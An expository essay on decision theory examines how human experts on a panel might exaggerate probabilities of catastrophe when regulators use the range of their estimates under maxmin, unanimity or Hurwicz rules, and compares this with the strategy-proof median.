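# Incentives for experts to report extreme probabilities of catastrophe when their range is used

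## What a range of expert probabilities is and how it is used

A range of expert probabilities is the interval between the lowest and highest probabilities that a panel's members give to an event. Decision-makers turn to such panels when an event is too rare for past frequencies to determine its probability, such as the failure of a new kind of reactor or an engineered pandemic. The experts often disagree, sometimes by a factor of a hundred. Decision-makers usually average the experts' probabilities. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* mentions a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of reactor accidents that gave every expert equal weight. The alternative is to keep the whole range and consider both ends when choosing a policy.

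Keeping the range protects minority opinion. It also gives considerable power to whoever holds, or claims to hold, the most extreme view, because that person can move one end of the range single-handedly. An expert who badly wants precaution, or wants to avoid it, may therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

### Credences, sets of priors and the convex hull

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out the standard view, on which a single probability function represents everything a person believes about the matter at hand. The function assigns a probability to each event, with 1 for events that are certain. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

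A set of priors contains the probability assignments that a decision-maker treats as admissible. Philosophers mostly use such sets to represent one person whose evidence does not justify an exact probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the set as a "credal committee", in which each function is the opinion of one imaginary member. An expert panel has real members, who can choose what they report.

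Suppose five experts, A to E, assign probabilities from 0.1% to 10% to a catastrophe. A precaution would sacrifice 4 units of whatever the decision-maker values and prevent a loss of 100 units. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 100 units times the probability of the catastrophe, so the precaution is worth taking when that probability is above 4%.

| Expert | Credence | Expected loss without precaution | Option that this credence favours |
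|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.1 | Inaction |
| B | 0.5% | 0.5 | Inaction |
| C | 2% | 2 | Inaction |
| D | 5% | 5 | Precaution |
| E | 10% | 10 | Precaution |

The mean of the five credences is 3.52% and the median is 2%. Both are below 4%, so a decision-maker who acted on either would not take the precaution, though the mean is close to 4%.

More generally, the range is the convex hull of the experts' probability functions, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. A set of probability functions is convex if, along with any two members p₁ and p₂, it contains every mixture λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂ with λ between 0 and 1.

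For one event, the hull is the interval from the lowest report to the highest. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that every function in the hull is a weighted average of the experts' functions. Its probability for the catastrophe is then the same weighted average of the five credences, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest, inclusive. Mixing A and E with weights of about 0.61 and 0.39 gives 4%, and other weights on the same two people give every other number from 0.1% to 10%. B, C and D could each move to any other credence inside the interval without changing the range.

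When experts judge several events, the hull can include opinions that contradict something they all agree on. Suppose two experts agree that a safeguard and its backup fail independently, but one gives each failure a probability of 10% and the other 50%. They then put the chance of a double failure at 1% and 25%. An equal mixture of their opinions gives 30% to each failure and 13% to both together, but independence would require 9%. The hull therefore includes opinions on which the failures are linked, although both experts deny it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana acknowledge that critics of convexity have raised this objection. The problem does not matter when the only question is the probability of a single catastrophe.

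### Why keep every opinion?

The main philosophical argument comes from *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry* (Levi 1985), which separates two things people call consensus, the shared agreements from which disputants can start a joint investigation and the conclusion they may reach at the end of it. An average of credences resembles the result of a vote or a bargain, and is neither kind of consensus. The five panelists don't already share the 3.52% figure, since none of them holds it, and nobody has gathered any evidence that leads to it.

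All five experts reject probabilities below 0.1% and above 10%. On Levi's proposal, as Stewart and Ojea Quintana develop it, the group rules out the probabilities that every expert rules out and treats the rest as permissible for use in decisions, including values that no expert holds. Levi's reason for including them is that weighted averages have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict", and people who suspend judgement should not exclude a possible settlement in advance.

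Levi also writes that the mere fact of someone's disagreement is insufficient ground for opening one's mind. His account applies only once people have decided to look for common ground with one another, and it doesn't specify who should be included. It also depends on people reporting the opinions they really hold. If E's true credence is 10% and E reports 90%, the resulting interval no longer shows what the panel agrees on.

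Stewart and Ojea Quintana add a formal argument. A pooling function normally combines the experts' probability functions into one function for the group. Theirs returns a set of functions, the hull, and they test it against conditions that the literature imposes on ordinary pooling. One of these, external Bayesianity, requires the result to be the same whether the experts learn a piece of evidence before or after pooling, so long as they agree on how strongly it bears on each hypothesis.

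Averaging fails this test because the result depends on whether the experts update before or after their probabilities are averaged. Suppose C and E, at 2% and 10%, both learn of evidence that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Their probabilities rise to about 16.9% and 52.6%, which average 34.8%. If they average first, to 6%, and then update, they get 39.0%. The range is 16.9% to 52.6% in either order. Weighted geometric averaging also passes this test, but it fails a second condition, that the pooled probability of an event should not depend on which other events are being considered. The hull satisfies both conditions, and when all the experts agree it gives their common opinion.

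These are real advantages, but they don't bear on honesty, because the conditions concern only how a pooling method treats the probability functions it is given, whatever their origin. Stewart and Ojea Quintana come close to the problem when they discuss a further condition, which requires evidence learned by one member to count as if the whole group had learned it. The hull violates this condition, and they welcome the violation because no individual's opinion should be "unilaterally imposed on the group". That reason is fair for the interval as a whole. If E alone hears something alarming, the lower end stays at A's probability, but the upper end rises, and E alone still sets it.

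The statistician Robert Nau raised an objection that applies even when the experts are honest. A range that must contain every opinion can never narrow as more are added, though one would expect a larger panel to be at least capable of more precision. The range also cannot give more weight to better-informed experts. In the example, a sixth expert at 3% would change nothing, while a sixth at 30% would triple the upper bound. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that whether this is a problem depends on what the range is for. Larger groups share less common ground, and a group should reduce its uncertainty by inquiry, since pooling opinions gives it no new information. They add that someone who treats the opinions as evidence has a different purpose and should weigh each expert's reliability. This matters here because an official who consults a panel about a catastrophe is usually treating its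 opinions at least partly as evidence.

Another argument for inclusion comes from the debate on the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious harm. Peterson (2007), in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?*, rejects the principle as a rule for action, arguing that it conflicts with other norms of rational choice, but defends it as a guide to belief. (According to *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Boyer-Kassem disputes the rejection, finding Peterson's assumptions about uncertainty and preference too restrictive.) Part of this guide is what Peterson calls the ecumenical principle, that a precautionary appraisal should consider all expert views, including those of experts who are not prominent or influential.

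Peterson states this in terms of belief rather than probability because he expects a merged figure to look more precise than it is. A decision-maker must believe what every expert believes, may believe what at least some experts believe, and must not believe what none of them believes. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, shares the worry about averages. If two equally reliable doctors have credences of 0.3 and 0.9 that a treatment works, their average of 0.6 hides the gap and makes the evidence seem to favour the treatment. But Elkin objects that a policymaker who may believe whatever some experts believe can side with the most famous one and disregard the others, which the ecumenical principle forbids. Peterson might answer that a policymaker can consider a view and then reject it, but a principle that required only this would hardly constrain anyone.

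Elkin proposes that, instead of following Peterson's rules, the decision-maker adopt the union of the experts' credences, here the set {0.3, 0.9}. Levi would also include the values in between, but this difference doesn't matter for the decision rules below. Both versions include every recognised expert's credence, and none counts for less than another, so the decision-maker can guard against an extreme report only by choosing which experts to recognise.

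### Three rules for choosing with a range

Making a decision from a range of probabilities requires a rule. One such rule, maxmin, picks the option with the highest minimum expected value over the set of priors. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derive it from axioms about preference and motivate it with an example due to Daniel Ellsberg. The example has two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black and the other with red and black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn can justify this preference, because red and black cannot both have a chance below one half. The preference is consistent, however, for a person who considers many possible mixtures and values each bet by the mixture that is worst for it.

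For this panel, the precaution has a value of −4 under every prior. Inaction has a value of −0.1 at A's credence and −10 at E's. The worst case is therefore −10 for inaction and −4 for the precaution, so maxmin selects the precaution, even though three of the five experts think it is a waste.

The set of priors in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is one that an observer could infer from the decision-maker's own preferences. Filling it with other people's reports is a further step, and this is where strategy enters, since nobody in Ellsberg's example stocks the urn in order to influence the bet. (Some researchers suspect that subjects choose as if somebody might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that Ellsberg's pattern comes from habits suited to bets whose odds another party can manipulate.)

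The Hurwicz rule, which carries the name of the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a fixed weighted average of its worst and best expected values over the set. Call the weight on the worst case α. Inaction then scores

−10α − 0.1(1 − α) = −0.1 − 9.9α,

and precaution scores −4 as before. Precaution wins if α exceeds 3.9/9.9, or about 0.39. With α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and with α = 0 it looks only at the best case. Since the value of precaution does not vary with the probability, a Hurwicz decision-maker here behaves exactly like someone with a single credence that lies a fraction α of the way up the range.

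Under the unanimity rule, a regulator abandons the default option only if another option is better under every prior in the set. Inaction is better at A's credence and precaution is better at E's, so the regulator keeps whichever is the default. Given the same five reports, a regulator will therefore require the precaution only if it already does.

Unanimity and maxmin are more closely related than they look. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, begin with a ranking that places one option above another only when every prior supports it, which leaves many pairs unranked. They show that if a decision-maker completes this ranking by preferring a certain outcome to an uncertain one whenever the priors disagree, the result is maxmin. In the panel example, precaution is the certain option because it costs 4 whatever happens,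 so maxmin agrees with the unanimity rule that has precaution as its default. Gilboa and colleagues grant that many people find maxmin unreasonably extreme when the set of priors represents hard evidence, and they mention that it could be applied to a smaller set.

All three rules depend only on the two ends of the range. Expected value is linear in the probability of the catastrophe, so each option's best and worst cases are at the ends, and an option that is better at both ends is better everywhere between them. It therefore does not matter whether one keeps Levi's full interval or Elkin's separate points.

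### What one exaggerated report can do

If E instead reports 90% and the others report as before, the range becomes 0.1% to 90% and the mean rises to 19.5%, but the median stays at 2%. This insensitivity makes the median strategy-proof under certain conditions, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

The effect on policy depends on the rule. Maxmin already favoured precaution and still does. Unanimity still favours the default, because A's 0.1% rules out a unanimous case for change. Under the Hurwicz rule, the weight above which precaution is favoured drops from about 0.39 to about 0.04, so a decision-maker with α = 0.2, who would have done nothing on the honest reports, now takes the precaution. A decision-maker who used the mean would also switch. The usual remedy for bad forecasts is to pay experts for accuracy, but this requires an outcome to score the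 forecasts against, and for a catastrophe the outcome may not be known in time.

E could have either of two different motives for the false report. A common-interest expert shares the decision-maker's values and wants the policy that their own credence warrants. At a true credence of 10%, E expects a loss of 10 from inaction and 4 from precaution, and so wants the precaution for reasons the decision-maker would accept. But if E knows that the decision-maker applies the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.2, E knows that an honest report will not lead to the precaution, and so has a reason to exaggerate even without being biased.

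An advocate is an expert who wants a certain policy more than their own credence would justify. Suppose E's true credence were 1%. The precaution would then cost 4 for an expected saving of 1, which is not worthwhile by the decision-maker's values, but E might want it anyway, perhaps because E's laboratory would supply the equipment. Other advocates oppose the precaution. An engineer whose firm would have to pay for it might hold a credence of 6% and report 0.01%, which would pull the lower end of the range below A's figure.

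## Find which bound the decision depends on and who gains by moving it

An expert gains from a false report only if it changes the decision in a way the expert likes. The incentive to lie therefore depends on what the expert wants and on the rule that turns the range into a decision. If a regulator published the interval from 0.1% to 10% but decided by some other means, E could widen the interval by reporting 90% but would gain nothing, because the decision would stay the same.

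Let L be the lowest reported probability and H the highest. If the precaution costs 4 and the possible loss is 100, every rule for a yes-or-no decision on the precaution amounts to comparing a probability with 4%.

| Rule | The regulator takes the precaution when | What one expert can force alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | H > 4% | Precaution |
| Unanimity, inaction as default | L > 4% | Inaction |
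| Unanimity, precaution as default | H ≥ 4% | Precaution |
| Hurwicz, weight α on the worst case | L + α(H − L) > 4% | Depends on α and on the other bound |

The cases below with experts A to E are hypothetical and don't come from the literature.

### Maxmin: one high report is enough

Gilboa and Schmeidler value an act f at

min E_P[u(f)], over all P in C,

where C is a closed convex set of probability measures and u measures how good each outcome is. Here the minimum is −4 for the precaution and −100H for inaction, so L has no effect.

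Suppose the panel consists only of A, B and C. The worst expected loss from inaction is then 2, at C's credence, and the regulator does not take the precaution. Now suppose B, who advocates precaution, reports 5% instead of the 0.5% B believes. The worst expected loss rises to 5, and the regulator takes the precaution. By B's own credence, society has paid 4 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. B's figure isn't wild, since D sincerely believes 5%.

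One expert can bring about the precaution by reporting a high probability, but preventing it requires everyone whose credence is above the threshold to report below it. If A opposes the precaution and reports 0.1% or zero, H stays at 5%, and ten more experts with low reports would not change that. On a panel of A, B, C and D, only D is above the 4% threshold, so D could prevent the precaution by reporting 3%. If E were there too, D and E would both have to report below 4%.

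A common-interest expert gains nothing by exaggerating under this rule. If the expert's credence is above 4%, an honest report secures the precaution the expert wants. If it is below 4%, the expert wants inaction, and a report above 4% would bring about the wrong policy. Understating doesn't help either, because if H is above 4%, that is due to someone else's report. Honesty is therefore at least as good as any other report, whatever the others do. E had a reason to exaggerate to a Hurwicz decision-maker with α = 0.2, but has none here.

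The same is true if the regulator scales the precaution to H instead of choosing yes or no. E gets the scale that suits a credence of 10%, and the others want a smaller precaution but cannot lower H. So under maxmin, an expert who exaggerates is either an advocate or mistaken about the rule, at least while the precaution has a fixed cost.

### Unanimity: the default decides who has the veto

The usual form of the unanimity rule comes from *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), which first circulated in 1986. Bewley calls sticking with the default under this rule "inertia". He states explicitly that inertia is an extra assumption that a rational person may satisfy, not a consequence of rationality.

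Suppose inaction is the default and the panel consists of D and E. Their estimates range from 5% to 10%, the precaution is better at both ends, and the regulator takes it. Now suppose D wants inaction, perhaps because D's employer would bear the cost of the precaution, and reports 1%. Inaction is better at 1%, so the regulator keeps to the default. E cannot undo this by reporting 20% or even 90%, because L is still 1%.

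When precaution is the default, power shifts to the people who report high figures. For example, a plant may already have the safety system and its operator may ask to remove it. If A, B and C reported honestly, they would all favour removal. But if B reports 5%, the system stays, whatever A reports. Apart from ties, the condition is the same as for maxmin, as one would expect from the result of Gilboa and colleagues.

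Under either default, common-interest experts have no reason to lie. Only whether a report is above or below 4% matters, and an honest report is already on the side the expert wants. E may be dismayed when D's 1% blocks the precaution, but reporting a higher number wouldn't change the decision.

According to Gilboa and colleagues, if a choice passes the unanimity test, the decision-maker can convince others that it is right. If an official must convince every expert before leaving the default, any expert can block the change by claiming to be unconvinced. The official can keep the default without convincing anyone. Whoever chooses the default therefore decides which side has the veto, usually before any expert has reported.

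What counts as the default is often debatable. Bewley concedes that the status quo is hard to define for someone planning a whole lifetime, and he offers three versions of inertia. In the loosest, people make approximate plans and abandon them only when they judge that an improvement requires it. By his intuitive test, a new alternative is one that was previously unavailable, and rejecting it means carrying on as before.

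Regulators can apply that test to one product and get two answers. A nanomaterial, for example, can consist of very small particles of a familiar substance but have quite different properties. In *Uncertainty*, an article on regulation without reliable probabilities, Farber (2012) finds it surprising that regulators gave nanomaterials the more favourable treatment meant for existing products, although their hazards were unknown. Suppose an agency keeps new substances off the market until it approves them, and leaves existing ones on sale until it restricts them. Under the unanimity rule, a single high estimate of the danger would keep a nanomaterial off the market if it were classed as new, and a single low estimate would keep it on sale if it were classed as existing. Advocates on both sides then have good reason to fight over the classification before the panel meets.

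Sometimes the default makes no difference because both ends of the range favour the same option. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, with no known probabilities within that range. The regulation is worthwhile even at the lower figure. An expert who wanted to stop it would have to put the benefits below $100 million, so the misstatement would have to exceed the $50 million gap between the lower bound and the cost.

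### Hurwicz: both bounds count

Hurwicz introduced his rule in a discussion paper of February 1951, according to M-Phi's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). He intended it for situations with so little evidence that a person cannot assign probabilities to the possible states of the world at all. He also found axioms that lead to the wider class of rules that depend only on an option's best and worst cases, and Kenneth Arrow later helped him tidy up those axioms.

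The axioms were written for states of the world, but they apply naturally to panels if each expert is treated as a state. Besides ordinary consistency, they require three things. An option must rank at least as high as another if no expert thinks it worse. Changing which expert gives which value must not affect the ranking. And if two experts agree about both options being compared, merging them into one must leave the ranking unchanged, so the number of experts who hold a view doesn't matter.

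Suppose three experts value option X at −1, −1 and −10, and option Y at −10, −10 and −1. The first two agree about both options, so the regulator can treat them as one. X is then worth −1 and −10, and Y is worth −10 and −1. These are the same values in a different order, so the regulator must be indifferent between X and Y. The order of Y's original values doesn't matter either, so an option worth −1, −10 and −10 also ranks equal with X. An option worth −1, −5 and −10 is never worse than that option and never better than X, so it must rank equal with both, and the middle expert's opinion has no effect on the ranking.

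Together with the first condition, treating all experts alike and ignoring how many hold each view make the decision depend only on the two extreme estimates, even though both requirements sound fair and cautious. M-Phi points out that the axioms come close to contradicting one another. They become inconsistent if one adds that an option must rank strictly higher when it is better in some state and worse in none. A regulator who wants the middle expert's view to count must therefore drop a requirement, and the obvious choice is to start counting how many experts hold each view, as the mean and the median do.

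If all five experts report honestly and α = 0.2, the regulator acts on a credence of 0.1% + 0.2 × 9.9%, or 2.08%. E has to report more than 19.6% to get the precaution. If A tries to prevent this by reporting zero, the lowest possible figure, E has to report more than 20%, which is only 0.4 percentage points higher.

Some of this is hidden in yes-or-no decisions, because raising a report further than necessary has no extra effect. Suppose instead that the regulator uses a single probability to set the scale of a safety programme, and that every expert wants the scale that suits their own credence. Under the Hurwicz rule with equal weights, the regulator's probability is the midpoint of the range, by the formula Binmore gives for a single event.

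If all the experts report honestly, the midpoint is 5.05%. E wants 10% and can get it by reporting 19.9%. A wants 0.1% and responds by reporting zero. E then reports 20%, which returns the midpoint to 10%, E's own credence. No expert can now do better by changing their report, because E is satisfied and the other four want a lower midpoint but cannot push the lower end below zero. E is a common-interest expert throughout. The decision-maker, who chose the midpoint to balance the two ends of the range, ends up using E's credence.

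This is because probabilities can't go below zero. A's honest report is 0.1%, so A can lower the midpoint by at most 0.05 percentage points. E's honest report is 10%, so E could raise the midpoint by 45 points by reporting 100%. If experts start from honest reports and adjust in turn, the midpoint settles at the panel's highest credence when all credences are below 50%, and at the lowest when all are above 50%. When there are credences on both sides of 50%, the two camps end up reporting 0% and 100%, and the midpoint is 50%. Experts on catastrophes usually give figures far below 50%, so using the midpoint mostly favours the most worried.

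Giving less weight to the upper end has a limited effect because E can compensate by reporting a higher probability. Once A has reported zero, E needs to report 10%/α, which is 50% when α is 0.2 and 100% when α is 0.1. E falls short only if the weight is below 0.1.

The advantage also depends on the scale, because near zero high reporters have more room to move in percentage points, while low reporters have more room in ratios. A regulator who thinks in orders of magnitude might use the geometric midpoint, the square root of L × H, which is 1% if the reports are honest. Even if E reported 100%, A could bring the result down to A's own estimate of 0.1% by reporting 0.0001%.

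### Regulators with a maxmin mandate

The law partly determines which rule a regulator applies. In the United States, cost-benefit analysis has been central to rule-making since 1981, and a White House office reviews the analysis for every significant regulation. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no agreed method for catastrophic outcomes whose probabilities nobody can quantify. According to Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020), maximin has had no formal role in American regulation. Sunstein thinks it is generally a terrible idea for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being, but that it is attractive under certain conditions.

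Advocates on both sides can exaggerate without knowing which rule the regulator will apply. When the precaution has a fixed cost, a higher report never makes the regulator less likely to adopt it under any rule in the table, and a lower report never makes the regulator more likely to adopt it.

*Risk Assessment under Ambiguity* (Heyen, Goeschl and Wiesenfarth 2015) compares a regulator under a cost-benefit mandate with one under a precautionary mandate, which it interprets as maxmin. In one example, the US Environmental Protection Agency must decide whether to approve a new pesticide. Approval is worth $500 million if the pesticide is harmless and −$500 million if it is harmful, and refusal is worth nothing either way. If the agency uses a single probability of harm, it approves the pesticide when that probability is below 50%. Under maxmin, it refuses whenever its range of probabilities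 for harm includes 50%.

The regulator in Heyen and colleagues' model has no panel, so suppose it consults three experts, who put the probability of harm at 20%, 30% and 40%. The worst expected value of approval is $100 million, and the regulator approves. If one expert instead reports 55%, the worst expected value falls to −$50 million, and the regulator refuses. Heyen and colleagues mention that in models like theirs the set of priors is part of the decision-maker's preferences, and that economists have associated its size with the degree of precaution. When the set comes from a panel, an advocate on the panel can set the regulator's degree of precaution.

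The mandate also affects how much the agency tries to learn. In the pesticide example, it can buy a test of low, medium or high precision. Net of costs, these tests are worth $103 million, $106 million and $73 million under the cost-benefit mandate, but $48 million, $46 million and $11 million under maxmin. The cost-benefit agency therefore buys the medium-precision test, while the maxmin agency buys the least precise one. Tests are worth less under maxmin because the pesticide is probably harmful under the agency's worst prior, so a test is less likely to lead to a useful approval.

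This makes exaggeration more damaging, because an inflated estimate of harm blocks the product and also lowers the apparent value of research that might show the estimate to be wrong. If one expert reports that harm is certain, no test result can change that prior, and under maxmin every test looks worthless. Heyen and colleagues suggest, for reasons unrelated to dishonest experts, separating the decision about research from the decision about the product. This would help here too, as long as whoever commissions the research does not rely on the same worst prior.

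Farber proposes a milder mandate, an "α-precautionary principle" based on the Hurwicz rule. An oversight body would set benchmark values of α so agencies could not each choose their own degree of pessimism. But someone must still judge which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and a benchmark for α does not limit that judgment.

His climate example shows how much the worst case can matter even to an optimist. He assumes a worst-case loss of $1,000 trillion, a best-case benefit from warming of $1 trillion, and α = 0.01. The weighted loss from doing nothing is still about $9 trillion. An expert who persuaded the regulator to double the worst case would raise this to about $19 trillion, while doubling the best case would lower it only to about $8 trillion. Here the expert exaggerates the size of the loss instead of its probability, but the imbalance is similar.

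Others would limit maxmin to special circumstances. Sunstein discusses a proposal by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who takes three conditions from John Rawls: the probabilities are unknown or very uncertain, the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes one could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. That condition might exclude a 90% report from E, but it would not exclude B's false 5%, which is all B needs under maxmin.

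### When the precaution is dangerous too

So far the precaution has had a fixed cost, so only H matters under maxmin. But many precautions have serious risks of their own. An option's worst case is at H if it gets worse as the feared event becomes more likely, and at L if it gets better because it does its harm when the event doesn't happen. Heyen and colleagues make the same point about their model, in which the payoffs determine which end of the range is worst.

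Their other example is the 2011 outbreak of toxin-producing *E. coli* in the European Union, which had 53 confirmed deaths. Officials had Spanish cucumbers taken off the market, and vegetable growers lost several hundred million euros. Later research pointed to bean sprouts from a German farm. In the model, the regulator gains €500 million by banning the contaminated vegetable and loses €500 million by banning the other. A cucumber ban does worst at the lowest probability that cucumbers are to blame, and a sprout ban does worst at the highest.

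When the range includes 50%, their maxmin regulator chooses between the two bans at random with equal chances, which has an expected value of zero under every prior. Common-interest experts can then be honest, because the regulator departs from this safe choice only when the whole range is on one side of 50%. (The effect on research is the reverse of the pesticide case, and the maxmin regulator buys the most precise tests while the cost-benefit regulator is content with medium ones.)

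But suppose that the regulator cannot randomise and has to ban exactly one vegetable, and that two experts give probabilities of 40% and 55% that cucumbers are to blame. The worst expected value is −€100 million for banning cucumbers and −€50 million for banning sprouts, so the regulator bans sprouts. The second expert expects this to lose €50 million. If they report 65% instead of 55%, the worst expected value of banning sprouts falls to −€150 million and the regulator bans cucumbers, which this expert expects to gain €50 million.

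With these payoffs, maxmin selects the cucumber ban whenever L + H is above 100%, which means the midpoint is above 50%. Common-interest experts therefore have the same reason to exaggerate as under the midpoint rule. They reported honestly in the earlier maxmin cases because one of the options had a value that did not depend on the disputed probability.

A precaution may also create a separate hazard with its own range of estimates. Sunstein objects to maxmin partly because eliminating one worst case can impose high or uncertain risks of another kind. If the precaution in the example of the five experts still costs 4 but could itself cause a loss of 100, with a probability that every expert puts at 1% or less, its worst expected value is −5. The worst for inaction is −10, so the regulator takes the precaution. If an opponent reports a 7% chance that the precaution will go wrong, its worst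 value becomes −11 and the regulator does nothing. Opponents could not change the decision with low estimates of the original threat, but they can now change it with a high estimate of the new one. E, who sincerely puts the two risks at 10% and 1%, still thinks the precaution is worthwhile and can restore it by reporting 12% for the original threat.

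## Compare the range with the mean and the median when experts are strategic

A regulator who worries about exaggerated reports could drop the range and act on the median instead. The argument for doing so is more than a century old. Galton (1907), in *One Vote, One Value*, considered a jury that has to assess damages and a council that has to fix a sum of money for some purpose. Every member has a figure in mind and should have as much authority as any other. Francis Galton, an English statistician, objected that an average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". (Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, describes the two examples, and its chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes the remark.)

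Galton argued for the median because a majority rejects any other figure. If the panel adopted its mean of 3.52%, A, B and C would all consider it too high. If it adopted C's 2%, two members would consider it too high and two too low. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) applied the idea to a contest at a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The median of the 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Galton gave the mean only in reply to a question and never defended it, according to *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, though people often retell the contest as a story about averages. In a later letter, Galton (1907) repeated that his main point was about majorities.

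Galton's ox-weighing contest is weak evidence about panels on catastrophes because its entrants had good reason to be honest. They had paid sixpence to enter, they could win a prize for accuracy, and the ox would be weighed. A jury setting damages is a better comparison, because the right amount cannot be measured and a juror who wants a large award can name an enormous one. Levy and Peart (2002), in *Galton's Two Papers on Voting as Robust Estimation*, connect Galton's letters to robust statistics, which seeks estimates that a few bad figures cannot spoil. Economists later studied whether people have a reason to supply bad figures in the first place.

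### Why nobody gains by misreporting to a median

Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if there are more than two possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof voting rules are dictatorships. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that other strategy-proof rules exist when people have single-peaked preferences and report only their favourite value. Experts helping to set the scale of a safety programme could well have such preferences. A common-interest expert's favourite value is their own credence, and the further the panel's figure lies from it on either side, the worse they think the programme is.

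The proof is short for three people. Suppose B, C and D have favourites of 0.5%, 2% and 5%, so that the median is 2%. C is satisfied. D would like a higher figure, but the median stays at 2% whether D reports 5% or 50%. If D reports less than 2%, the median falls, which D doesn't want. Similarly, B would like a lower figure, but the median stays at 2% if B reports anything below that and rises if B reports more.

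This argument holds whether or not the other two experts are honest. Their reports mark out an interval. If the third report falls inside it, that report is the median, and if it falls outside, the median is the nearer end of the interval. An expert who reports their favourite value therefore gets the available median closest to it, which is also the best one for them if their preferences are single-peaked.

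The minimum and the maximum are strategy-proof for similar reasons. Under the maximum, an expert can make the result any value at or above the others' highest report. An expert who reports their favourite value gets it if it is at least that high, and otherwise gets the others' highest report, which is the closest available value. The same reasoning applies to the minimum, with the directions reversed.

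Moulin also identified every rule of this type. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, restate his result for rules that treat all experts alike. Such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it adds some fixed numbers, known as phantom voters, to the reports and takes the median of the whole list. If the rule must also adopt any figure on which everybody agrees, it comes down to

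g(r₁, …, rₙ) = median(r₁, …, rₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁),

where the r's are the n reports and the α's are the phantoms.

For a panel of five, the rule takes the median of the experts' five reports and four fixed values, called phantoms. With all four phantoms at zero, the rule gives the minimum report, and with all four at 100% it gives the maximum. With two at zero and two at 100%, it gives the ordinary median. With all four at 4%, the result is 4% unless all five reports are above 4% or all five are below it, in which case the result is the report closest to 4%. This is similar to the unanimity rule, under which a regulator leaves the default only when everyone agrees. No choice of phantoms gives the mean, so the mean is not strategy-proof.

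A yes-or-no decision also fits the theorem, because Laraki and Varloot's definition of single-peaked preferences lets an expert be indifferent over a stretch of values. E wants the precaution and doesn't care whether the panel's figure is 5% or 50%, so long as it exceeds 4%. The median of five reports exceeds 4% exactly when at least three of them do, so a regulator who uses the median is in effect taking a majority vote on the precaution. *Statistical Investigations* describes a similar scheme of Galton's from 1899. A jury would choose two sums, and jurors would vote by show of hands for less than the smaller, between the two, or more than the larger, without each having to name an amount. Galton would then estimate the median from the counts.

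### The range can be strategy-proof as well

The minimum and the maximum are also the two ends of the range, so calling the range open to manipulation and the median safe is too simple. *On strategy-proofness and single-peakedness* (Klaus and Protopapas, 2020) extends Moulin's theorem to rules that return an interval. In one of its examples, a town marks out a public parking zone, and drivers know that they will find a space somewhere in the zone, but not where.

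In Klaus and Protopapas's model, a person prefers one interval to another if its best and worst points are both at least as good and at least one of them is better. Two intervals cannot be compared if one has the better best point and the other has the better worst point. Even so, they set a demanding standard for strategy-proofness, which requires the interval that results from an honest report to be comparable with every interval the person could have produced by lying, and at least as good.

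They prove that a rule that depends only on people's favourite values is strategy-proof exactly when one rule of Moulin's type sets the lower end of the interval and another sets the upper end. The range of the reports is therefore strategy-proof, since its ends are the minimum and the maximum. E, for example, cannot gain by misreporting. The honest range of 0.1% to 10% already contains E's favourite, 10%, so its best point for E cannot improve. Its worst point for E is 0.1%, which E cannot remove because it is A's report. Reporting 90% would only add values that E considers too high, and reporting 5% would remove 10% from the range.

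Klaus and Protopapas use the midpoint of the range as their example of a rule that depends only on favourites but is not strategy-proof, and E's report of 19.9% in the earlier midpoint case shows why. Blending reports creates the incentive to exaggerate, because an expert can then offset someone else's figure by overshooting with their own. The Hurwicz rule and the mean both blend reports, whereas maxmin with a fixed-cost precaution uses only the highest one, so there is nothing to offset.

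However, the theorem assumes that experts judge an interval by its best and worst points, which makes sense for an expert who doesn't know which value inside it will matter. If E knows that the regulator acts on the midpoint, E will prefer a range of 0.1% to 19.9% over the honest one. Klaus and Protopapas's result therefore shows that using the range doesn't in itself encourage lies, but a rule that the regulator applies to the range afterwards still might.

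Groups can sometimes gain from a lie even when individuals cannot. Klaus and Protopapas give an example with three people whose favourite points are 0, 0.5 and 1, and a rule that returns the interval from the smallest report to the second smallest. Honest reports give 0 to 0.5. If the middle person reports 0.6, the interval becomes 0 to 0.6. The middle person is no worse off, because their best point in the interval is still 0.5 and their worst is still 0. The third person is better off, because their best point moves from 0.5 to 0.6.

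The full range doesn't have this weakness under the same preferences. Everyone's favourite is already inside it, so widening it helps nobody. A group can narrow it only if the expert at one end agrees to have their own figure left out, which would leave that expert worse off. An interval that omits the most extreme report at each end is still strategy-proof for individuals, but not for groups.

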